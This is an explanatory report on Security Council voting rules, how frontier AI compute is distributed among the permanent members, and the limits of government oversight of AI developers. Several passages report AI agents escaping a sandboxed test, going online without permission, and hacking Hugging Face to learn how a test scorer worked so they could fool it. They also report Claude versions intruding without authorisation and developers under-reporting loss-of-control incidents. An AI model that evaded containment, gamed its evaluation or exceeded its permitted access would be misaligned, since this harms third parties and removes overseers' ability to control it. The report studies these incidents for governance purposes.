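# The UN Security Council's Permanent Members and the Distribution of Frontier AI Capability

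## The Council's five permanent seats and what counts as frontier AI

The United Nations Security Council, the UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security, has fifteen members. Five of them (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent, and each can block almost any decision by voting against it. Since 2023 the Council has held meetings on artificial intelligence. The most powerful AI systems come mostly from private companies in two of the five permanent members, the United States and China. Diplomats, company heads and researchers disagree about whether a body with this membership can deal with the risks of the most advanced AI, and much of the disagreement is about voting rules that date from 1945.

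### Nine votes and the veto

Article 23 of the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, names the five permanent members of the Security Council. The General Assembly, where all 193 member states sit, elects the other ten for two-year terms. The Assembly is supposed to give most weight to a state's contribution to peace and security, and also consider geographical spread. Permanent members face no such test, so they cannot lose their seats by failing one.

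Under Article 27, each member has one vote, and every decision needs nine votes in favour. On anything other than procedure, those nine must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". This phrase is the whole legal basis of the veto, a word the Charter does not use. In practice, the Council does not require all five permanent members to vote yes, as a literal reading would. According to the United Nations' *Voting System*, a permanent member that dislikes a resolution but does not want to block it may abstain, and the resolution still passes if it has nine votes in favour.

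The voting rules give the elected members more weight than people tend to assume. Even if all five permanent members agree, they need the votes of four of the ten elected members. Any seven members can block a resolution by withholding their votes, because that leaves only eight of the nine needed, but only a permanent member can block one alone.

Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but essentially only when the Council is acting under Chapter VI, the part of the Charter on peaceful settlement. The duty does not extend to Chapter VII, which covers enforcement, so a permanent member may veto sanctions against itself. This is probably the article's most important provision for AI, since the two states with most of the advanced systems are both permanent members.

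### Votes that no permanent member can block

Procedural decisions also need nine votes, but the veto does not apply to them. This distinction came out of wartime bargaining. At the 1944 Dumbarton Oaks talks in Washington, where the Allies drafted plans for the new organisation, the Soviet delegation wanted a veto that could stop the Council from even discussing a matter. The British wanted to deny the veto to any state that was party to the dispute. According to doc.surf's *United Nations Security Council*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, the American, British and Soviet delegations agreed at Yalta in February 1945 that each of the "Big Five" could veto any action but none could prevent debate.

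That left open which matters are procedural, and members fought over this in the early years. In April 1949, the General Assembly recommended a long list of decisions that the Council should treat as procedural, according to Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods*. *The Procedure of the UN Security Council* reproduces the list that eventually emerged from Council practice, which includes putting items on the agenda, adjourning a meeting, rulings by the Council's president and invitations to participate.

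Members seldom put procedural questions to a vote. Sievers and Daws, in *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000*, counted 32 such votes up to August 2025. A permanent member can lose one. On 11 December 2017, China called a procedural vote to try to stop the Council from discussing human rights in North Korea, but the discussion went ahead for the fourth year running (Security Council Report, *In Hindsight*, 2018). By the same rule, neither the United States nor China can, on its own, keep the Council from debating AI if nine members want the debate, though either can veto a resolution.

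### What the Council can order

Most UN bodies can only make recommendations, but the Security Council can make binding decisions, which all member states have agreed to carry out under Article 25 of the UN Charter. Its strongest powers are in Chapter VII. To use them, the Council must first determine under Article 39 that there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so the Council decides by vote whether one exists, and any permanent member can veto that determination.

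Once it has made that finding, the Council can turn to Article 41, which covers measures short of force, such as cutting economic relations, transport and communications, or breaking off diplomatic ties. The list is not exhaustive, and a ban on shipping AI chips to a state, or on renting it data-centre capacity, would seem to fit. If such measures would not be enough, or have already failed, Article 42 allows action by air, sea or land forces. Article 2 bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, and how a government regulates its own technology companies looks very much like such a matter. But enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which depend on the finding, are exempt from that bar.

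The Council's powers apply to states, so if it wanted a developer to stop training a model, it would have to direct governments to make the developer stop. The most important government would usually be that of the country where the developer works. If that country is the United States or China, it could veto the resolution.

Article 26 makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments. Supporters of a Council role in AI might invoke it, but the precedent is poor. *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019), published by the independent organisation Security Council Report, describes the one serious attempt to use it. The Council set up a commission on conventional armaments in 1947, the Soviet Union walked out of it in 1950 in a dispute over who represented China, and the Council dissolved it in 1952. Members have made little effort to revive the article since.

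### Why the seats are hard to change

Changing the Council's permanent membership requires amending the Charter. Under Article 108, an amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly and then ratification by two thirds of all member states (129 of the present 193), including every permanent member. Article 109 also allows a general review conference to propose amendments, but these need the same ratifications. Each permanent member can therefore keep its seat indefinitely by withholding ratification.

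| Decision | What it needs | Can one permanent member block it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put AI on the agenda, or invite an outsider to speak | 9 of 15 votes | No |
| Find a threat to the peace, impose sanctions, authorise force | 9 of 15 votes, with no permanent member against | Yes, by voting no |
| Change the permanent seats | Two thirds of the General Assembly, then ratification by two thirds of member states and all five | Yes, by not ratifying |

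States have amended the Charter five times. The Council has grown only once, on 31 August 1965, when it went from eleven members to fifteen with the addition of four elected seats, and the required majority rose from seven votes to nine. Proposals to enlarge it again, some with new permanent seats, have circulated for decades.

Two permanent seats have changed hands without a Charter amendment. The People's Republic of China replaced the Republic of China, whose government had retreated to Taiwan, on 25 October 1971, and Russia took over the Soviet seat on 24 December 1991. Article 23 still uses the old names. Security Council Report calls the need for all five permanent members to agree the biggest obstacle to significant amendment. Consistent with this, the permanent membership has changed only when it was unclear which government represented a state that already had a seat.

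### Why these five

The UN says the five received permanent seats because they had "key roles in the establishment of the United Nations" and the drafters expected them to go on playing important roles in keeping the peace. This is close to circular, since the states that wrote the rules got the seats. The wartime alliance is a better explanation. Article 106 of the Charter, a transitional clause, gives interim responsibility for joint military action to the parties to a declaration signed in Moscow on 30 October 1943, "and France". Those parties were the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and China, the main Allied powers in a war still going on. France, which had spent four years under German occupation, was added to them. There was also some bargaining over the list. The Americans floated a sixth seat, for Brazil, which the heads of the Soviet and British delegations opposed.

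The permanent seats predate nuclear weapons, so they were not a reward for having them, although the same five states are the nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises. Delegates signed the Charter in San Francisco on 26 June 1945, twenty days before the United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The Chinese bomb belonged to the government in Beijing, but the government in Taipei held China's seat until October 1971, so nuclear-armed governments did not hold all five seats until then.

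The mistake is common and has been made in the Council itself. In a Council debate on AI in September 2025, the South Korean president, Lee Jae Myung, said that the emerging threat of nuclear weapons was the UN's central concern at its founding, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. That fairly describes January 1946, when the General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission on atomic energy, but not the Charter. The Charter is therefore not a precedent for giving seats to the states that lead in AI.

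### Frontier AI, compute and open-weight models

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, discussing chemistry and translating a contract, unlike a model that only reads X-rays. The systems include agents, which are models connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line so that they can carry out long tasks with little supervision. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, similarly describes frontier AI as "the most advanced AI models currently available". Both definitions are relative, so a country can fall behind the frontier without losing any capability if others move ahead. This complicates any rule that would allocate seats by capability.

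Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. Training sets a model's parameters, or weights, the many numbers that determine how it responds. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, most of which are in the United States and China.

In July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council (*9381st meeting*, 2023) that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world leaving very little trace. This is true of model weights, which are stored in files, but much less true of compute, which fills buildings and draws about as much power as a town. Most proposals for monitoring AI from outside therefore start with the chips.

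Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights. Users of a closed model send requests to the company's servers, so the company can watch for misuse and cut people off. A government acting on a Council order could, at least in principle, shut down a closed model, but the same order would achieve little against an open-weight model because nobody can recall the copies once a developer has published the weights.

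Clément Delangue, who heads the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, argued before the Council in September 2026 for wider use of open-source AI, so that a few companies or countries do not end up with all the capability. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that July after escaping their testing environment. Delangue told the Council that his company had relied on a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable American tools were more restricted, as Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) reports.

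### The risks that speakers have raised

Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, warned the Council in September 2026 about catastrophic misuse, loss of control over AI systems, and concentration of power. Speakers had raised the same worries at the Council's first AI debate three years earlier. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said there that a system able to help people understand biology might also help them make biological weapons, that developers do not understand their own systems well, and that a small number of companies were building them.

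Misuse is the AI risk that best fits the Council's existing work. The Council has treated terrorism and the spread of weapons as threats to the peace for decades, and France argued in September 2026 that AI belongs on its agenda because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain.

Loss of control is a stranger case because there may be no attacker. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister who called that meeting, writes in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026) that he was persuaded by the Hugging Face break-in and by unauthorised intrusions into a company's infrastructure by versions of Anthropic's model Claude. In both, AI systems acted outside the limits their developers had set. Neither was a threat to the peace in the sense the Council is used to, and France's argument is about what more capable systems might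 do.

Concentration of power is the hardest of the three to fit into Chapter VII. It is not obviously a threat to the peace when a few firms become very influential, and the states best able to limit those firms are the ones that benefit from them.

### Guests without a vote

Only states can join the UN, so no company can hold a seat on the Council. Articles 31 and 32 of the Charter, which let non-members of the Council take part in its discussions without a vote, also cover only states. The Council can instead invite company heads under rule 39 of its provisional rules of procedure, which covers people it considers competent to supply it with information. The British presidency used this rule in July 2023 to invite Clark and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In September 2026 the guests were Delangue, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

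Invitations are procedural, so no permanent member can veto a guest. Barrot writes that he decided to *convoquer* the company heads, a verb that can mean "summon", but rule 39 gives the Council no means of making anyone attend, answer a question or hand over a document. Clark himself told the Council that companies have an information advantage over governments. A briefing reduces that advantage only a little, because the company chooses what to disclose.

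Council votes and frontier AI capability are mismatched in two ways. France, Russia and the United Kingdom can each veto decisions about systems that come mostly from other countries, and the companies that build those systems have no vote and no direct obligations to the Council. A regulator need not own what it regulates, so the mismatch does harm only if it changes outcomes. For example, a state with little frontier AI might block rules that the leading states had accepted, or the Council might be unable to learn what the companies have built. The real difficulty may instead be that the two leading AI states both hold vetoes. The question is therefore whether the mismatch matters for preventing misuse, loss of control and concentration of power.

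## How frontier AI capability is divided among the five permanent members

The most quoted figures on which countries have the computing power for AI come from the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026). The report put 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in the United States in 2025, 15% in China and 10% in the rest of the world. A cluster is a large group of specialised chips wired together to work as one machine. The report gives no separate figures for Britain, France or Russia, which fall within the remaining 10% along with all other countries, including Japan, Germany, India and the Gulf states.

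### Where the 75% comes from

The panel took its count of the machines from Pilz, Rahman and colleagues' *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, an April 2025 paper based on a dataset at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. The researchers searched the web for terms such as "GPU cluster" (GPUs are the chips that most AI runs on), used a language model to extract machine names from the resulting articles, and added more from public lists. They then looked up each machine's chips, owner and location by hand.

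Epoch AI, which has since retired this dataset, estimates that it covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity in March 2025. The American machines that make up 75% of the dataset are therefore only 7.5–15% of the world's compute, and the location of the machines missing from the dataset must be inferred. Epoch thinks the overall distribution is still broadly representative. That may be right, but a search of news articles and press releases mostly finds machines that their owners publicize, and Chinese owners have reasons to keep quiet. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who use Epoch's data, treat its Chinese figures as lower bounds.

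Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, instead uses customs records and domestic chip production to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Both sets of figures come from Epoch, but the two methods would err in different ways and give nearly the same American share, so that share is probably about right.

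China's share is less certain, mostly because smugglers have evaded US restrictions on exporting the best AI chips to China. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, or about a third of China's total compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China.

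It is unclear how many of these chips the 10% estimate includes. If it includes none, and they make up a third of China's total, China's share would be about 14%, still far below that of the United States.

China's domestic chips are unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch expects Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch also estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

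### Where the leading models come from

China produced about a third of the world's notable AI models in 2025, at least twice its share of compute. Using Stanford University's AI Index, the United Nations panel counts 59 notable models from American institutions that year, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world. China's share is rising fast. In 2023, the same index listed 61 American models and 15 Chinese ones, according to a summary by Fudan University in Shanghai.

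But such a count gives a small specialised model the same weight as one that was very expensive to train. Using data up to August 2026, Poleg weights the models in an Epoch database by training compute and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. The method divides each model equally among the countries involved in making it, so the American and British shares depend heavily on whether the database lists a company such as Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has a Californian owner, as American, British or both.

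The best models are American. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into a single score. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, beating OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 169.

China's strength is in open-weight models, and these can already do serious harm. Epoch's researchers tested whether GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could exploit security flaws after a fix is published but before it reaches users' computers. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model used the fixes to build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each and without human help. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome, but such attacks previously took a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a frontier model. Compute is therefore a better guide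 to which country will reach a dangerous capability first than to which countries will have it a year later.

### Britain

Britain's strongest claim to be a frontier AI power is Google DeepMind, a former London start-up that Google bought in 2014. It is one of the five developers with the most compute, all of which are American-owned. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates DeepMind's compute in late 2025 at about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because outsiders cannot tell how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products.

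Britain has few AI supercomputers. Pilz and colleagues list it among the traditional supercomputing powers that now play "marginal roles" in AI supercomputing.

Britain is much stronger in testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities such as hacking and help with biological weapons. It also provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by a large international group of experts. According to the United Nations panel, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The panel also says that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. Britain's institute, too, relies on the goodwill of developers, most of them American, for much of its access.

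### France

France has Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023 that is Europe's best-known developer of general-purpose models and has released many of them with open weights. Its output is small by American or Chinese standards. Mistral and all other developers outside the United States and China together accounted for 13 of the notable models that the panel counted for 2025.

France's compute is also small so far, though much more is planned. In May 2025, Epoch AI described France's role as marginal, along with Germany's and Japan's. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which draws on a database of known and announced sites, projects that Europe will have about 2 gigawatts of AI data centres by the end of 2026 and almost 21 gigawatts by 2031. France would have 37% of the 2031 total, or nearly 8 gigawatts, about four times the 2026 figure for all of Europe.

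The forecast assumes that companies and governments will build most of what they have announced, which is optimistic for projects of this size. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* models what makes data centres worth building, and finds that the time needed to get electricity to a site matters more than the price of the electricity. France's large fleet of nuclear power stations is therefore an advantage only if the country can connect new sites quickly.

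### Russia

Russia is the hardest of the five to measure, because neither the United Nations panel's figures on compute and models nor Epoch's headline shares give separate numbers for it. Its main developers are Sber, a state-controlled bank that makes the GigaChat models, and Yandex, a search company with its own language models. Their work is not negligible, and the panel's sources on health include an article about a medical assistant that runs on GigaChat.

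Sanctions have hurt Russia in at least two ways. American and European export controls, tightened sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, stopped Russian companies from legally buying advanced AI chips. Sanctions also helped to break up Yandex. In 2024 its Dutch parent company sold the Russian business, kept some of the operations abroad and renamed itself Nebius. Nebius, based in Amsterdam, now rents out AI computing power, so part of what was once Russia's leading technology company adds to other countries' capacity.

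Russia may have more chips than public counts show, because those counts rely on press reports and customs forms, and a buyer under sanctions has good reason to avoid appearing in either. Chip controls also do not stop anyone in Russia from downloading a Chinese open-weight model, although running one for many users takes a lot of hardware.

### Suppliers outside the five

No permanent member can make the best AI chips on its own. The United Nations panel lists steps in the supply chain where one company has at least 80% of the world market. Nvidia, which designs AI chips, is American. TSMC, which manufactures the most advanced chips, is Taiwanese, and ASML, which makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, is Dutch. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly. The three largest makers have more than 60% of that market, and two of them,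 SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean.

The Netherlands and South Korea sit on the Council only when the General Assembly elects them. Taiwan is not a UN member at all.

Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States. It also calculates that Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory. The United States, in turn, depends on China for some of its chip supplies. Its chipmakers buy more than 5% of their equipment and materials from China, according to Ruberry (2026), *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*. China also has some 90% of the rare earths that chip manufacturing requires.

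Counts of finished data centres leave out countries' roles in making chips. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea are among the countries that share the remaining 10% of clusters, but a halt in production at TSMC would slow every frontier developer within months. A body that wanted to limit the growth of AI through chips would need the cooperation of these three countries more than that of Britain, France or Russia.

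### Three vetoes and a tenth of the compute

Britain, France and Russia have three of the five vetoes but at most about 10% of the compute in the UN panel's figures. Their actual share is lower because that 10% also covers more than 180 other countries. Even if the three split the full 10% equally, each would have about 3.3%, and the United States would have more than twenty times as much as each of them.

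| What is counted | United States | China | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power of known clusters, by location, 2025 (United Nations) | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| AI chips by destination, since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Notable models, 2025 (United Nations) | 59 | 35 | 13 |

The upper limit depends on the dataset. Epoch's customs figures leave about 18% for everyone else, which nearly doubles the limit for the three. Neither limit is close to the actual share for Britain and France. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), all the publicly reported major AI data centres in Europe combined appear to have less computing power than a single site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic.

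The 60% figure is also slightly odd, because a single veto blocks a resolution just as three would. The calculation doesn't measure how often the three states would want to use their vetoes.

The United States and China hold two of the five vetoes and between 82% and 90% of the world's AI computing power, so the five permanent members together have at least that much. No country outside the permanent membership has a large share. The important countries missing from the permanent membership are those that supply the chips.

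### Counting owners or testers instead

The UN panel's 75% figure describes where machines are located, but people often read it as a measure of control. The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel* (2026) says the United States "controls" three-quarters of the computing power, and GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) says the two leading countries "largely" control the infrastructure. Pilz and colleagues also write in one place that the United States owns 75% and in another that it hosts 75%. They warn, however, that location does not determine who uses the machines, since customers can rent many of them over the internet.

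Epoch AI has also counted compute by owner, using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned the most, according to Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. The total American share must be higher still, because the 71% excludes other American companies. The figure also includes machines abroad, so a Microsoft data centre near Paris would count as French by location and American by ownership. Britain and France fall even further behind on this measure, and some of France's expected gains by 2031 may belong to foreign companies.

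Counting compute by who owns the chips can miss who uses them, since most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to the notes to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. If compute is instead credited to the country where the developer using it has its headquarters, Britain is roughly level with China. Epoch's smuggling estimate implies that all of China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while DeepMind alone had between 1 million and 2.5 million. Britain's position on this measure depends entirely on DeepMind, which Google owns.

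Other countries show similar gaps. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and record which ones each country occupies. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are linked to nine elements, but only one of these involves production or operations on Swiss soil. Vietnam is linked to one element through company headquarters and four through activity on its territory. They caution that neither kind of link proves that a government controls the activity. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, similarly notes that domestic data centres may still depend on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services and OpenAI's models.

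Ranking the five members by their skill at testing models gives another order. There is no measure of this skill comparable to the figures for chips, but Britain would be near the top, and France and Russia would probably still be well behind. This ranking may be the most useful one for the Council, because its members would need someone who can tell whether a model is dangerous, and testing a model takes a small fraction of the compute needed to train one.

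| If one ranks by | Position of Britain | Position of France | Position of Russia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location of compute | Marginal | Marginal now, with large plans | No separate figure |
| Ownership of compute | Lower still | Lower still | No separate figure |
| Headquarters of the developer using it | Close to China, because of DeepMind | Far behind, with Mistral | Far behind, with Sber and Yandex |
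| Skill in testing models | Near the top | Probably well behind | Probably well behind |

### What the figures miss

Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. A country's total includes both training new models and everyday uses such as answering customers' questions. Totals measured in raw computing speed also understate the value of newer chips. According to Bogaart and colleagues, chips' performance in running finished models can improve much more than their raw speed does, which presumably favours countries that can buy the latest chips.

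Comparing countries by these measures also assumes that they all have the same goal. Chan (2026) told a US House committee in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most tasks. If he is right, a ranking by the best model or the largest cluster understates what China is getting from AI. Military and intelligence systems are another gap in the measures, because governments seldom publish what they have.

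All these numbers become outdated quickly. Josh You calculates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024. If the world's total computing power for AI has grown at the same pace, the machines that existed in March 2025 make up only about a fifth of today's capacity. The UN panel's shares are based on the March 2025 stock and were already more than a year old when the panel published them.

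The American lead has held through this growth so far, though the Carnegie Endowment calls it fragile because of permits, domestic political opposition and limits on the electricity grid. The order below the top two is much less settled. Europe 2031 forecasts that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will overtake Europe's combined share, with the Gulf states among those spending heavily. If seats went to the countries with the most compute, one could just as easily go to the United Arab Emirates as to France in 2031.

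## Private companies that hold the models but no seat

Companies own most American compute and nearly all the leading American models, but the US government casts the vote on the Council. For that vote to represent OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, the government would have to know roughly what the companies know about their models and be able to make them carry out a decision. In June 2026, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which shows that the government can give companies orders. But in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and for about a week nobody in government appears to have known whose agents they were.

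### What the companies hold

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on machines it controls, and outsiders test the model on the developer's terms. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. Nguyen writes with government experience, having been chief AI officer of the National Security Agency. The US government has its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, but the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, describes their pre-release tests as voluntary for the companies.

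Companies also decide which of their own test results to publish. Fortune (2026) reports that in August 2026, OpenAI announced that its upcoming model Astra had reached a "critical" threshold, meaning it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. OpenAI both set the threshold and decided that Astra had reached it.

Some models never reach outside testers. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release. A government that tests only models due for release would not have tested it.

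### Who knew about the Hugging Face attack, and when

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment, but they got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report, as described in Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

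| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using an improvised message board and going online without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which detects them and shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in, which it has reported to law enforcement |
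| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 23 July | A White House official tells Reuters that the president's technology adviser has been briefed |

Hugging Face, the victim, knew about the attack before OpenAI, the model's developer. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that the company could not tell which model was behind the attack, or even whether it was open or closed. Only OpenAI had the records that could identify the model, and it did not know to check them. The permanent members other than the United States presumably learned of OpenAI's role when the public did, from the company's blog post.

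California, OpenAI's home state, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days under SB 53, but the law did not apply to the hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. At a hearing in August, a state official said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

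California sued OpenAI in November. The state alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 cases of losing control of agents during testing but admitted to investigators that there were more than 80, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026). No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI says it has been open about the problem and that every major AI lab has it. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models hacked real systems during testing.

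One incident is enough to prove that a developer can lose control of its agents without any government knowing. It can't show how often this happens, and the known cases are a poor sample. This one became public because the victim noticed the attack, published its findings and was an AI company able to analyse it. If California's figures are right, the public had heard about at most a third of OpenAI's incidents. KQED notes that silence from other developers, including the Chinese ones, does not mean they have had no such incidents.

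The Council would be in a weaker position than California, which has subpoena power and courts, and where OpenAI has its head office. The US government could get more from the company if it used its national security powers, but members of Congress who asked OpenAI for key records have had little success, according to Mission Local.

### What outside investigators could establish

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best public evidence of what outsiders can learn about such an incident. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents sent each other.

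METR corrected the usual account of the attack. OpenAI had said in July that its models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. METR found that the agents already had a way to produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could fool the scorer. It also found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. So a few capable outsiders can learn important things quickly if a company gives them the data.

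OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first signs in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's systems. The terms also excluded the questions of whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and how well the company investigated and responded. The investigators could not question the main model. They had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the records, and these ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

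OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, and that OpenAI was forthcoming and supplied more data when asked. But METR admits that while drafting it was aware that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. Any investigator who needs an invitation will have this problem. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but almost none of what OpenAI's managers knew or should have done.

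### Washington's order to Anthropic

A month before the Hugging Face attack, the US government showed how quickly it can stop a company from offering a model. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter issued under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards, and the models returned on 1 July.

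Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that an administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with concerns about Fable 5. The administration then pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 initially to a small group of government-approved partners. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called this an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

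These cases show that governments can exert some control over frontier developers. If the United States voted for a Council resolution restricting a closed model, it could probably make an American company comply within days. But Anthropic obeyed, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen if a company refused and went to court. The order also covered who could use two finished models, which is much easier to control than a company's internal research.

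The United States overruled Anthropic rather than representing it, and did so in a way that singled out foreigners, including users in the other four permanent members. An American vote on the Council would reflect what the administration wants, which may be quite different from what the companies want or know.

The rules are also hard for other states to see. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finalised a "voluntary" framework for frontier models in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose some of the model access that makes it useful, and other Council members would depend even more on what the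 US government tells them.

### Beijing's hold over Chinese developers

The Chinese government has broader legal powers over its companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges all organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies whose publicly available services could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Inspectors can also require these companies to explain their training data and how their algorithms work.

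The state also has less formal means of control. In November 2020, regulators halted the share offering of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised them in a speech. In 2021, a state-backed company took a 1% stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a seat on its board. These cases show that Beijing can discipline a technology company. Neither was about AI safety, so they don't show that officials know what happens inside a developer's test environment.

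The 2023 rules do not cover organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. They would therefore not cover an accident in internal testing, which California's law did not cover either, although China's cybersecurity laws might still apply. Chinese developers also publish the weights of many of their best models, so Beijing could block a new release but could not recall weights that are already public.

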